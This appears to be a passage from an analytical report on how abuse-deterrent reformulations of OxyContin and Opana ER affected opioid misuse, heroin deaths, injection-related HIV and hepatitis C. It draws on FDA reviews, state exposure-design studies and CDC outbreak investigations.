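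Canadian pharmacies dispensed 44.6 percent fewer controlled-release oxycodone tablets per person after a tamper-deterrent version replaced the old one, according to *Trends and uptake of new formulations of controlled‐release oxycodone in Canada*. The rate fell from 26.4 tablets per 100 people in February 2012 to 14.6 in April 2016.

The Canadian case is useful because an unprotected version came back. Between December 2012 and July 2013, generic controlled-release oxycodone without the deterrent took 16 percent of the market. In the formula's terms, this was a lawful substitute with a relative harm close to 1, because it was the same drug without the protection. Its arrival appeared to have little effect on the total amount of controlled-release oxycodone that pharmacies dispensed. Uptake varied widely by province. By April 2016, the generic version made up 55 percent of these tablets in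 Quebec, 26.9 percent in British Columbia and 1.6 percent in Prince Edward Island.

The return of an easily crushed tablet did not bring sales back to their old volume. Pharmacy records cannot show whether it brought back the old abuse, because they count tablets and not what people do with them. They also cannot distinguish a user who quit from one who moved to heroin, since both disappear from the records.

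### The four studies the FDA required

To meet the FDA's demand for evidence from the community, Purdue eventually submitted four studies. The Hospitalist (2020), a medical news publication, reported their sizes and main results:

| People or events studied | Size | Result for OxyContin | FDA reviewers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments of people in or entering treatment | 66,897 assessments | Snorting and injecting down by up to 52% relative to other opioids | Fairly compelling for these routes |
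| Calls to poison centers | 308,465 calls | Calls about intentional exposures down by up to 28% | Unclear whether the reformulation was the cause |
| People entering methadone clinics or treatment programs | 63,528 people | Abuse down by up to 27% relative to other opioids, with no information on route | Mixed, not compelling |
| Insured patients who filled an opioid prescription | 297,836 on OxyContin, 659,673 on other opioids | No evidence of an effect on overdoses | Unclear whether overdoses fell |

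All four studies were observational. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021), a newsletter article from the advocacy group Public Citizen, notes that they used non-random samples and followed trends from two years before the reformulation to as much as five years after. Public Citizen had testified against Purdue's interpretation of the data, but the verdicts quoted in the article come from the FDA's reviewers.

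Comparison drugs such as morphine and hydrocodone were included to measure the background trend. If abuse of every opioid was falling, only the extra fall in OxyContin abuse should be credited to the new tablet. Substitution distorts this comparison, because the more users switch to a comparison drug, the more effective the safeguard appears. For example, if OxyContin abuse falls by 30 percent and some former users move to the comparison drug, raising its abuse by 10 percent, the relative fall is 36 percent (1 − 0.70/1.10). A user who moves to heroin doesn't distort the comparison in this way, but the comparison doesn't count the resulting harm either.

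The insurance study avoided this difficulty by counting opioid overdoses, which are harmful whichever opioid is involved. But it followed only people who had filled prescriptions, so it missed those who got their tablets only from friends or dealers. The hard tablet may have affected them most.

Patients may also have moved between the groups. Some doctors may have reserved the new OxyContin for patients they considered at risk, which would make the tablet look worse than it was. Some patients at risk of overdose may have switched to an easily crushed drug, such as immediate-release oxycodone, which would raise the comparison group's risk and make the new tablet look better. The advisers who reviewed the studies raised both possibilities, but the data were not enough to tell which effect was larger.

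### The advisers' three votes

Two FDA advisory committees met jointly in September 2020 to discuss whether the reformulation had led to a "meaningful reduction" in abuse, misuse and overdose, according to the FDA's agenda, *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020). The members never agreed on how large a reduction would count as meaningful.

The Hospitalist reports that FDA advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had reduced abuse by routes other than the mouth. Only two members accepted that it had reduced overall abuse, and only one that it had reduced overdoses. Worst Pills, Best Pills, which cites the FDA's final minutes, gives a single count of 26 to 2 against the claims about overall abuse and overdoses. That matches The Hospitalist's count for overall abuse but not for overdoses.

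Even among those who voted yes, few rated the evidence as better than moderate. Most yes voters relied on the study of treatment assessments, and the FDA reviewers had cautioned that this evidence came mainly from people with advanced substance use disorders.

The advisers' vote on overall abuse reflected their doubts about what had caused the decline in OxyContin abuse after 2010. They heard that many studies pointed to such a decline, and the declines described above range from 27 to 49 percent. But the authorities were closing "pill mills", clinics that sold opioid prescriptions freely, at about the time the new tablet appeared. New treatment centers were also opening, and opioid prescriptions of all kinds fell by 41 percent between 2012 and 2019. A general decline could have had any of these causes, so it was much weaker evidence about the tablet itself than a decline in snorting that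 outpaced the decline for other opioids.

The votes on overall abuse and overdose therefore mean that the studies had not shown a benefit, though there may still have been one. The emergency physician Lewis Nelson, a member of the panel, called the quality of the evidence "fairly poor", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say*. He said it is hard to establish what caused an overdose, since several drugs are often involved.

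The split between the votes also reflects the difference between reducing misuse by one route and reducing it overall. Among the 88 people who told Cicero and Ellis that they had used both tablets, the share who had ever snorted or injected OxyContin was 92.8 percent for the old tablet and 50.6 percent for the new one, while the share who had swallowed it rose from 55.4 to 80.7 percent. Snorting and injecting fell by almost half, but everyone in the group went on abusing OxyContin.

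A user who switches from snorting or injecting OxyContin to swallowing it is probably safer than before. But a study that recorded only snorting and injecting of OxyContin would count both that user and one who left OxyContin for heroin as successes. To detect the switch to heroin, a study has to track people's use of other drugs. The Los Angeles Times noted that several studies had found users switching to generic pain pills and illegal opioids, in patterns that varied widely between regions and populations. The FDA's reviewers thought overdoses from substitutes might have outnumbered any that the new tablet prevented, and judged it unclear whether the reformulation had a net benefit for public health.

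Some people who begin by swallowing opioids later move on to snorting or injecting them. A tablet that is hard to crush might stop that progression before it starts, in people who would never think of themselves as having been blocked. This effect could be more important than any of those above, but nobody in the treatment studies measured it. Cicero and Ellis acknowledged that they could not tell from their data whether it occurred, and they called for future studies.

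The advisers' votes did not bind the FDA, and the agency had not asked them to vote on the label, as the trade publication Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse* noted beforehand. As of May 2026, the FDA had neither narrowed the claim that the tablet is "expected to" reduce snorting nor replaced it with a statement about observed results. The label in *OXYCONTIN (oxycodone hydrochloride) extended-release tablets* (2026), from the drug's current maker, Knoa Pharma, summarizes the abuse-deterrence evidence in the same words as the FDA's 2019 version. It covers the laboratory tests and the snorting trial but none of the four required studies, and it still describes epidemiological data as coming "when available".

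## Whether heroin deaths replaced painkiller deaths

Heroin deaths in the United States changed little between 1999 and 2010 and then more than tripled by 2014, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Deaths from prescription opioids had climbed steeply for a decade but leveled off at about the time the new OxyContin arrived. This pattern fits what people in treatment said about moving to heroin, but other changes may also have contributed. Heroin was getting cheaper, states were tightening their rules on opioids, and the authorities were closing pill mills. Purdue switched tablets everywhere at once, so no state kept the old one for comparison.

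### Comparing states by their earlier misuse

Alpert and colleagues got around this problem with an exposure design, which compares places that relied on a product to different degrees before it changed. Where few people misused the old OxyContin, few had to quit, adapt or find another drug when it disappeared. If the new tablet pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have grown most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Anything that affected all states alike, such as a national fall in the price of heroin, cancels out.

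To measure exposure, they used the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a large annual government survey that asks people aged 12 and over whether they took OxyContin that nobody had prescribed for them, or took it only for the feeling it caused. The share who had done so in the past year, averaged over 2004 to 2009, ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. The data on deaths came from the national file of death certificates, which covers everyone who died and lists the drugs involved.

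The main equation is

Y_st = α_s + γ_t + δ_t × OxyContin_s^Pre + ε_st

where s stands for a state and t for a year. Its terms are:

- Y_st is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in that state and year.
- α_s is a constant for each state. It absorbs lasting differences, such as a heroin market that was always larger.
- γ_t is a constant for each year. It absorbs whatever moved all the states together.
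- OxyContin_s^Pre is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before the reformulation, in percent. It stays fixed over time.
- δ_t is the number the study is after. It gives the extra heroin deaths per 100,000 in year t that go with each additional percentage point of earlier misuse, compared with 2009.
- ε_st is the variation that the other terms leave unexplained.

Economists call this an event study because it produces a separate δ for each year before and after the event. If δ stays near zero until 2010 and then rises, states with high and low misuse were moving in parallel and drew apart once the old tablet was gone. Attributing that gap to the reformulation requires assuming that the states would otherwise have stayed parallel, which nobody can observe.

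Two invented states show the arithmetic:

| | Earlier OxyContin misuse | Heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2009 | Heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.4% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| State B | 1.0% | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Deaths rose by 1.5 more in State B, which had 0.6 percentage points more misuse, so δ for 2013 is 1.5/0.6, or 2.5 deaths per percentage point.

### More heroin deaths, but no clear change in the total

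The design works only if the reformulation reduced misuse more in the more exposed states, and Alpert and colleagues found that it did. OxyContin misuse fell by nearly 50 percent in the quarter of states where it had been highest and rose slightly in the quarter where it had been lowest. Each percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with a fall of 0.8 points between 2008–2009 and 2012–2013.

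Before 2010, a state's OxyContin misuse was almost unrelated to its heroin deaths, with a correlation of 0.019. The yearly δ stayed close to zero until the reformulation, then rose each year from 2011 through 2013. A simpler version of the model, which allows a jump and a change of slope in 2011, gives 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013 for each percentage point of earlier misuse. Dividing 2.5 by the 0.8-point fall in misuse gives the study's headline figure of 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point of misuse that the reformulation removed.

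The 2.5 is more reliable than the 3.1, because the number of deaths per person who stopped misusing OxyContin depends on which years are used as the baseline for misuse. Measured against 2004–2007 instead of 2008–2009, misuse fell by only 0.4 points for each point of exposure, and dividing 2.5 by 0.4 would give about 6. The evidence that exposed states had more heroin deaths doesn't depend on the baseline.

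The study's best-known estimate is that the reformulation may account for as much as 80 percent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This estimate comes from extending the trend across states to a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse. In the invented example, State A's rise of 1.2 would shrink to 1.2 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.2. In the real data, heroin deaths rose by 101 percent, compared with a predicted 21 percent without the reformulation. Every state had some misuse, so the 80 percent figure extrapolates beyond the observed data and is much less certain than the finding that heroin deaths grew faster in more exposed states.

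The comparison is harder for prescription opioids, because deaths from them were already growing faster in states with high OxyContin misuse. The estimated effects on all such deaths range from a moderate fall to a slight rise, and none differs clearly from zero. Alpert and colleagues found better evidence of a fall when they looked only at the class of drugs that includes oxycodone. They also found signs of an increase in deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl.

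Total overdose deaths, which include every drug, showed no statistically significant change. The point estimates indicated slightly more deaths but were too imprecise to distinguish a modest benefit from a modest harm. Alpert and colleagues concluded that the reformulation had shifted deaths from one drug to another without lowering the total. Their data show no visible reduction, but they can't establish that the number of deaths prevented exactly equaled the number added.

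### Ruling out other causes

Heroin deaths grew with OxyContin misuse in particular. Alpert and colleagues tested whether states with high OxyContin misuse would have seen more heroin deaths anyway, because they had a worse opioid problem or fought it harder. They added each state's misuse of painkillers in general to the model as a kind of placebo, since a policy against all opioids should have had its largest effect where general misuse was high. With both measures in the model, the estimate for OxyContin rose from 2.5 to 3.6, while the one for general misuse turned negative.

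Florida was the most obvious state to exclude as a check, because its pain clinics had sold opioids to buyers from much of the eastern United States until the state began closing them in 2010 and 2011. Leaving Florida out raised the estimate slightly, to 2.7. Also leaving out Kentucky and West Virginia, where many of the pills had reportedly gone, lowered it to 2.2. The estimate for the western states alone, which few of those pills reached, was 2.7 but much less precise.

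The result also held when the model accounted for prescription databases, pill-mill laws and medical marijuana laws. Heroin prices, unemployment and house prices did not change in a way that could explain why the states diverged. Cocaine deaths were not related to earlier OxyContin misuse, as they might have been if demand for drugs in general had grown in those states.

Another check replaced the survey measure with the amount of oxycodone shipped to a state relative to hydrocodone, a similar painkiller. The pattern was the same, so the result doesn't depend on what people admitted in a survey. But the shipment data combined OxyContin with every other brand of oxycodone, so they couldn't show whether OxyContin or its competitors were responsible.

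### Heroin deaths turned upward in September 2010

Evans, Lieber and Power tried to date the change to within a few months, which a state-by-state comparison of yearly data can't do. They used monthly and quarterly data in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2018; published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2019). For each possible date between the start of 2009 and the end of 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it. They then calculated an F-statistic, which is large when two separate curves fit much better than an unbroken one. The date with the largest F-statistic is the most likely turning point.

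| National series | Most likely break | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone shipments | Third quarter of 2010 | Yes |
| Oxycodone prescribed to insured patients | August 2010 | Yes |
| Recreational use of painkillers | Second quarter of 2010 | No |
| Medical visits for heroin poisoning | September 2010 | No |
| Heroin deaths | September 2010 | Yes |

Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet on 5 August 2010. Shipments of seven other opioids showed no clear downturn in that quarter, so the change was specific to oxycodone. If anything, the reaction looks too quick, because pharmacies were still using up old tablets, which made up 7.4 percent of OxyContin prescriptions as late as January 2011. Alpert and colleagues placed the break in their model in 2011 for this reason.

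Evans and colleagues then sorted the states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths were above or below the median in 2008 and 2009. They used earlier heroin deaths as a sign of how easily people could buy the drug. The upturn in heroin deaths was largest in states above the median on both measures, where the monthly death rate would have doubled in about a year and a half.

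They also counted deaths from heroin and prescription opioids together. The combined rate grew more slowly after August 2010 in three of the four groups of states, but not in the states with plenty of both drugs. Those states did significantly worse than states with high oxycodone use and little heroin. The reformulation may therefore have saved lives where heroin was hard to get.

Evans and colleagues wrote that nationally "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death", but their test is weaker than that wording suggests. The most likely break in the combined national series again fell in August 2010, but its F-statistic was only 1.21, too small to rule out that nothing had changed. The data are therefore consistent with one-for-one replacement, but also with somewhat better or worse outcomes.

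Evans and colleagues give Florida's clinics a larger role than the other study does. They identified the states whose residents had often been hospitalized in Florida because of opioids. The trend in heroin deaths most likely broke in October 2011 in these states, when Florida's new law took full effect, and in August 2010 in the other states. By the end of 2014, heroin deaths had grown 4.5-fold in the first group and 3.5-fold in the second, so closing the clinics could explain at most about a quarter of the first group's increase.

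### The rise in heroin use before 2010

Wilson Compton of the National Institute on Drug Abuse and two co-authors reviewed the evidence in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016 and doubted that such policies were the main cause. According to Tetrault's summary of the review in *Exploration of the Complex Interrelationship Between Nonmedical Use of Prescription Opioids* (2016), the shift from prescription opioids to heroin seemed to be under way before the authorities acted against inappropriate prescribing. Government survey data reported in *Vital Signs* (Jones, Logan and colleagues, 2015) show that past-year heroin use rose from 1.6 per 1,000 people in 2002–2004 to 2.6 per 1,000 in 2011–2013.

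An early rise in heroin deaths weakens any claim that the reformulation alone created the heroin epidemic, but it is less of a problem for the claim that the reformulation made the epidemic worse. Alpert and colleagues also saw heroin deaths edge upward from 2007, but they argued that this doesn't explain the sharp upturn in 2010, or why heroin deaths followed similar trends in states with high and low OxyContin misuse until that year and then diverged.

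Compton and his co-authors also stressed that few painkiller users go on to heroin. According to MDedge's *Increased heroin use may not be linked to rise in prescription opioid*, they cited a figure of 3.6 percent within five years of starting. But that can still be many people, since about 10.3 million Americans misused prescription opioids in 2014, and 3.6 percent of that number is roughly 370,000.

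Cheap heroin and the new tablet may have combined to raise heroin deaths. Evans and colleagues report that the price of a pure gram of heroin, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012. Suppliers had also spread from the cities into suburbs and small towns. If people had not known where to buy heroin, far fewer would have switched to it when the tablet became hard to crush.

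### Generic oxycodone and Opana ER

The state comparisons treat OxyContin as the main form of oxycodone that people misused. It made up about 70 percent of the oxycodone supply in the early 2000s, but Purdue then lost its patent protection and generic versions entered the market. After a court released detailed records of pill shipments, Zhang and Guth (2021) calculated in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* that OxyContin made up only 18 percent of oxycodone by weight in 2006. Most of the rest was generic oxycodone, which people could still crush after 2010.

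Zhang and Guth repeated the exposure design for 379 metropolitan areas, measuring exposure to OxyContin and to generic oxycodone separately. In areas with high OxyContin exposure, increased sales of generic oxycodone made up for 55 to 68 percent of the lost OxyContin sales, depending on the method. OxyContin exposure no longer predicted heroin deaths when the model included both measures, but they reproduced the earlier finding when they left out generic oxycodone.

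This is a serious challenge, because areas that used a lot of OxyContin usually used a lot of generic oxycodone too. If a study measures only one of them, its estimate may include the effects of both. But the overlap also makes the effects hard to separate in a study that measures both. In Zhang and Guth's main model, the link between generic oxycodone and heroin deaths grew over time but was not statistically significant either.

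Zhang and Guth's measure of generic misuse is also indirect. The national survey didn't ask about generic oxycodone, so they used answers about Percocet and two similar brands, because people on the street called generic pills "Percs". They counted anyone who had ever misused the drugs. When they counted only past-year misuse for OxyContin, as Alpert and colleagues had done, a link between OxyContin and heroin deaths reappeared in the state-level data. They think this version unfairly favors OxyContin as the explanation, since the survey had no past-year figure for the other drugs. They reject the idea that the reformulation alone caused the heroin epidemic, but they accept that it may have led some users to heroin.

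*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023), a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, used the same shipment records and found a different substitute, Opana ER. This was a long-acting tablet of oxymorphone, another strong opioid, and users could crush it to get the full dose, as they could with the old OxyContin. Its sales roughly doubled in the 18 months after August 2010, offsetting about 41 percent of the fall in OxyContin sales. In February 2012 its maker introduced a crush-resistant version too, and sales dropped back to their earlier level.

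Graham and colleagues reproduced the finding that heroin deaths rose most in states that had used a lot of OxyContin. They then added to the model each state's use of Opana ER between the reformulations of the two drugs. In states with high Opana ER use, heroin deaths rose further, but only after the 2012 reformulation of Opana ER. Some users seem to have moved from OxyContin to Opana ER and later to heroin. They estimate that, without Opana ER, heroin deaths would have grown by 231 percent between 2009 and 2016 instead of 343 percent.

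Opana ER may also explain why painkiller deaths did not fall. Deaths from prescription opioids rose by 41 percent over the same years, and in the model the shift to Opana ER accounts for nearly all of that growth. Like the 80 percent figure for heroin, this estimate relies on a scenario that nobody observed, and it assumes that states with high and low use of Opana ER would otherwise have had parallel trends.

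Zhang and Guth found that the largest shift was toward other brands of oxycodone, but Graham and colleagues found no shift toward them. The two studies compared different areas and measured exposure differently, and nobody has yet reconciled their results. Sales records also include both patients who changed medicines on their doctor's advice and people looking for a high.

The formula for R can accommodate several substitutes. The term for people who switch, s·r, becomes a sum:

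R = b·v + s₁·r₁ + s₂·r₂ + …

r is close to 1 for a crushable painkiller of similar strength and probably well above 1 for heroin. If most people who switched chose other pills, the reformulation would have had little effect on deaths at first. The effect could grow later if those pills also became harder to abuse, and a study that ended too soon would miss it.

### Why a survey and the death records disagree

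Wolff, Dowd and colleagues (2020), several of whom worked at the FDA, studied individuals instead of states in *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin on prescription pain*. The Pain News Network article described earlier was based on this study. They used answers to the national drug survey from 81,400 adults who had misused a prescription painkiller by 2010. About 17,000 of them had misused OxyContin and formed the exposed group. The other 64,400 had misused only other painkillers.

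If the new tablet drove people to heroin, heroin use should have risen more among people who had misused OxyContin than in the comparison group. Wolff and colleagues compared the changes in the two groups using odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the odds of heroin use changed by the same proportion in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means they rose less, or fell more, in the OxyContin group.

| Behavior in the past year | OxyContin group, before and after | Comparison group, before and after | Adjusted odds ratio |
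|---|---|---|---|
| Misused a prescription painkiller | 55.8% → 41.9% | 29.7% → 23.8% | 0.79 |
| Used heroin | 5.6% → 7.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% | 1.01 |
| Used heroin for the first time | 1.7% → 1.7% | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.42 |

The odds ratio for painkiller misuse is encouraging because it covers all prescription painkillers, so some people evidently stopped misusing pills altogether instead of changing brands. Wolff and colleagues concluded from the two heroin results that any increase in heroin deaths was probably not due to people switching from OxyContin.

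Part of the disagreement comes from whether the change is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Heroin use rose by about a third among people who had misused OxyContin and by a similar proportion in the comparison group, so the odds ratio is close to 1. But the increase was 1.8 percentage points in the OxyContin group and only 0.2 points in the comparison group. The number of deaths depends on how many additional people use heroin, and the OxyContin group had nine times as many per 1,000 people. Similarly, the ratio for starting heroin is low because the comparison group's tiny rate roughly doubled, while the OxyContin group's much higher rate stayed flat.

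Heroin use growing by the same proportion everywhere can't be the whole explanation. That would have increased deaths most in states that already had many of them, but before 2010, states with high OxyContin misuse had no more heroin deaths than others. The flat rate of 1.7 percent is also evidence against a wave of former OxyContin users trying heroin for the first time.

People who already used heroin may also have started using it more often. Someone who took heroin occasionally while OxyContin was easy to crush, and daily afterwards, counts as a past-year heroin user in both periods. The surveys would show no change in whether that person used heroin, though their risk of death would have risen a great deal. Many people could have made this change, since most heroin users in the treatment surveys were also abusing prescription opioids.

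A rough calculation supports this reading. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.5 percent of heroin users die of an overdose each year. Alpert and colleagues attribute 1.10 heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 to the reformulation. At a 0.5 percent death rate, that many deaths would require 2.2 additional heroin users per 1,000 people. But Jones and colleagues report that heroin use rose by only 1.0 per 1,000 over about nine years, counting increases from all causes. So either heroin users were dying at a higher rate than before, the survey missed many of them, or the estimate of 1.10 deaths is too high.

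The survey certainly missed some heroin users. It left out homeless people and those in prisons and other institutions, relied on people to admit to using heroin, and could not include anyone who had already died. Treatment records, which avoid some of these problems, agree better with the death records. Alpert and colleagues found that by 2012, each percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with about 51 more treatment admissions and 1.7 more deaths from heroin per 100,000 people.

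The groups in the survey were also broad. Anyone who had misused OxyContin even once, years before, counted as exposed, though the new tablet made no difference to people who had already stopped. Including them pulls the estimates toward no effect.

The two designs also differ in how they count effects on bystanders. If former OxyContin users drew heroin dealers into a town, other people there could have started buying heroin too. Their deaths would add to an exposed state's toll, but in the survey their heroin use would raise the comparison group's rate and make the OxyContin group look better.

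The survey and the death records therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The state comparisons show more heroin deaths where OxyContin misuse had been common, but they do not identify who died. The survey makes it unlikely that many former OxyContin users tried heroin for the first time because of the new tablet. Both results could be true if most of the additional deaths were among people who already used heroin, had never misused OxyContin, or were not reached by the survey.

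### What an unchanged death toll implies

If total overdose deaths did not change, R for deaths was near 1, but the studies leave a wide margin around that figure. Let H be the number of deaths that the blocked users would have suffered with the old tablet, and D the change in total deaths that the reformulation caused. Then D = (R − 1)·H, which gives

R = 1 + D/H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 2 deaths per 100,000 people and that a study estimates D as zero, give or take 1. R could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, so the reformulation might have halved the deaths in this group or increased them by half. Overdoses unrelated to OxyContin add noise to the estimate of D without making H any larger, so even good death records leave R very uncertain.

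R could also be 1 even if most of the blocked users gave up opioids. Evans and colleagues put the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at 0.15 percent for people who misuse painkillers and 0.5 percent for heroin users, which would make r about 3.3. If nobody got past the new tablet's protection, 30 percent of users moving to heroin would offset the benefit of the other 70 percent quitting (0.3 × 3.3 ≈ 1). People who crushed OxyContin probably ran a higher risk than the average painkiller misuser, so the true r was likely lower and the break-even share higher, though that share could still have been under half.

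Evans and colleagues think the total number of people misusing painkillers or heroin was most likely lower after the reformulation, because painkiller misuse declined and heroin users were comparatively few. That would be a gain for those people and their families, but Evans and colleagues doubt that it outweighed the lack of progress on deaths. One estimate attributes 89 percent of the economic cost of opioid abuse to deaths.

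Alpert and colleagues' estimates also cover only the three years after the change, while people who die of a heroin overdose typically do so five to ten years after they start using the drug. The estimates would therefore miss some deaths among people who switched to heroin, as well as the benefit to young people who never got used to crushing OxyContin and might otherwise have died in the 2020s.

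## Harms that safeguards can add

A safeguard leaves things worse when R is above 1, either because the substitute is dangerous (a high r) or because the way around the safeguard is (a high v). People who never misused the product may also bear a cost. Let H be the harm the blocked users would have done without the safeguard, and L the burden on legitimate users in the same units. Then

change in total harm = (R − 1)·H + L

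If R is 0.9 and H is 100, the safeguard prevents 10 units of harm, so it is not worthwhile if its burden exceeds 10. There is no common unit for overdoses, infections and pharmacy bills, so the formula is mainly a reminder that an R below 1 is not enough to justify a safeguard.

For OxyContin, the main worry was the substitute, heroin. The painkiller Opana ER is the best-documented case of a dangerous bypass.

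### Opana ER: from snorting to injecting

Oxymorphone, the drug in Opana ER, is strong, but the body absorbs only about 10 percent of a swallowed dose, so people who wanted a high had good reason to snort or inject it. According to Fields (2017), in *Regulatory History of Opana ER*, the FDA approved a harder, gelling tablet in December 2011, which replaced the original over the first months of 2012. The agency refused to let the maker, Endo Pharmaceuticals, claim on the label that the tablet deterred abuse.

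The new tablet had done well in a snorting trial. On a 100-point liking scale, 38 recreational users gave it an average peak score of 70.3, against 87.8 for plain oxymorphone powder. That is a reduction of about 46 percent under the FDA's formula, compared with 31 percent for OxyContin, although the OxyContin trial used crushed original tablets for comparison. In March 2017, an FDA pharmacologist told the agency's advisers that this success might predict a shift to injection. Snorting had become less rewarding, swallowing wasted most of the drug, and laboratory tests had shown that people could still inject it. For OxyContin users, swallowing was a better alternative to snorting, and most of the blocked users in Cicero and Ellis's interviews who stayed with the drug swallowed it.

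Calls to poison centers about Opana ER abuse show the change:

| Route of abuse | 2010–2011 | Mid-2013 to mid-2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Snorting or inhaling | 98 calls (34%) | 39 calls (21%) |
| Injecting | 19 calls (7%) | 53 calls (28%) |
| All calls, including other and unknown routes | 290 | 190 |

Because the later period is a year longer, yearly averages give a fairer comparison. Average yearly calls about snorting fell by 36, while those about injecting rose by about 8. If calls tracked harm, injecting would have to be more than four times as harmful as snorting for the change to have increased harm overall. That is plausible, since injecting can spread HIV. But prescriptions for Opana ER peaked in 2011 and then declined, so the new tablet can't have caused the whole fall in snorting.

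FDA reviewers, whose slides accompany those of Fields, found compelling evidence that the reformulation had moved Opana ER abusers from snorting to injecting. They were less sure that it had increased injection in the population. Injection was already rising before the 2012 reformulation, and generic oxymorphone later had similar injection rates. Much of the increase came from a few areas, especially Tennessee. Tennessee's share of the treatment assessments in one study grew from 2.3 to 12.1 percent, which would have raised the study's average injection rate even if nobody had changed their behavior. The reviewers still saw the shift towards injection among treatment sites that took part throughout the study.

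### A blood disorder and an HIV outbreak

In August 2012, a kidney specialist in Tennessee reported three unexplained cases of a rare blood disorder in which clots form in small vessels and red blood cells break apart. Marder, Kirschke and colleagues (2013), in *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse*, counted 15 cases by the end of October, none of them fatal. They compared these patients with 28 people at a methadone clinic who had also injected drugs recently. Fourteen of the 15 patients had injected the new formulation of Opana ER, compared with 8 of the 28 others. The odds of having injected it were 14 to 1 among the patients and 8 to 20 in the comparison group, a ratio of 35. With so few people, the true ratio could lie between about 4 and 312.

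The protective material probably caused the disorder. FDA scientists injected guinea pigs with the tablet's inactive ingredients and saw similar damage to the blood and kidneys. They traced it mainly to polyethylene oxide, which makes the tablet hard and turns it into a gel. OxyContin contains the same substance, but doctors have rarely seen the disorder in people who inject it, and in 2017 the FDA could not explain why.

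The larger disaster came in Scott County, Indiana. A small community there had 5 HIV diagnoses from 2004 through 2013. Between November 2014 and November 2015, health workers diagnosed 181 people in a single outbreak (Peters 2016). Of these, 88 percent had injected oxymorphone in the previous year and 92 percent also had hepatitis C. Genetic tests of the virus from 159 patients showed that 157 had closely related infections, so a single strain had spread quickly through a network of people who shared syringes.

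In an early report, *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (May 2015), Conrad, Bradley and colleagues wrote that people most often injected tablets "not designed to resist crushing or dissolving". If that was right, the new tablet's safeguard had little to do with the outbreak.

Interviews that summer suggested otherwise. Brooks (2017), in *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA ER*, presented them to the FDA's advisers for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Researchers interviewed 25 people privately and 31 in groups, and had photographs ready for anyone who couldn't describe their tablets, though few needed them. Several people said they had snorted Opana ER until the tablet became too hard to crush, and had then started to inject. "I'd rather snort than shoot," one of them said. The researchers identified which tablet people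 had used more carefully than the first report had, but they interviewed only a small and mostly self-selected group.

The gel added to the danger because using up a single portion took several injections. Other causes were unrelated to the safeguard. The drug wore off quickly and left severe withdrawal, so people injected many times a day. A whole tablet could cost $200, and friends often pooled their money for a quarter of one and shared equipment. Indiana law prohibited syringe exchanges until the governor declared an emergency in March 2015, and the community lost its free HIV testing when a clinic closed in 2013.

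One person told the interviewers they turned to Opana ER after failing to find any OxyContin. Someone who made that switch and then began injecting had reacted to two safeguards in a row, and a study of either product alone would capture only one of those reactions. However, some people had injected Opana before it became hard to crush. Brooks also described a 2011 hepatitis C investigation in New York State, in which Opana was the prescription opioid that people most often reported injecting.

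### The FDA's request for withdrawal

In March 2017, the FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the new Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. In June, the FDA asked Endo to take the tablet off the market. This was the first time the agency had tried to remove an opioid from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse (FDA, 2017). Janet Woodcock, who directed the agency's drug center, spoke of "dangerous unintended consequences". Endo agreed in July (Brennan, 2017, *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*).

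The request covered only the reformulated tablet, and generic copies of the crushable original were still on sale that spring. Endo had petitioned the FDA in 2012 to rule that it had withdrawn the original for safety reasons, which would have forced the generics off the market. The agency refused in 2013 because the data did not show that the old tablet was more prone to abuse. As a result, unprotected versions stayed on sale after the protected one was removed. Users injected them about as often relative to supply, so it is uncertain how much the withdrawal reduced injection.

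Some advisers wanted the FDA to put deterring injection ahead of deterring other routes, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Strategy On Abuse-Deterrent Opioids Needs Rethinking, Panelists Say*. The formula supports this order, because if a safeguard blocks the most harmful route first, people who stay with the product can only move to a less harmful one.

### Hepatitis C and later overdoses

OxyContin's reformulation may also have spread infection, because many of the people who moved to heroin injected it. *A transitioning epidemic* (Powell, Alpert and Pacula, 2019) found that hepatitis C infection rates rose by 222 percent from 2004 to 2015 in states where earlier OxyContin misuse was above the median, and by 75 percent in states where it was below. This comparison is a simpler version of the exposure design used in the research on heroin deaths.

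The more exposed states started at 0.350 infections per 100,000 people and the others at 0.260, according to The Hospitalist's *Vigilance is imperative*. If the percentages apply to those rates, infections rose by about 0.78 per 100,000 in the more exposed states and 0.20 in the others, a difference of 0.58. RAND's *Reformulation of OxyContin to Discourage Abuse Linked to Higher Rates of Hepatitis* (2019), a press release from the research organization where Powell and Pacula worked, describes the groups as almost identical beforehand. The more exposed states began about a third higher, although that gap was not statistically significant.

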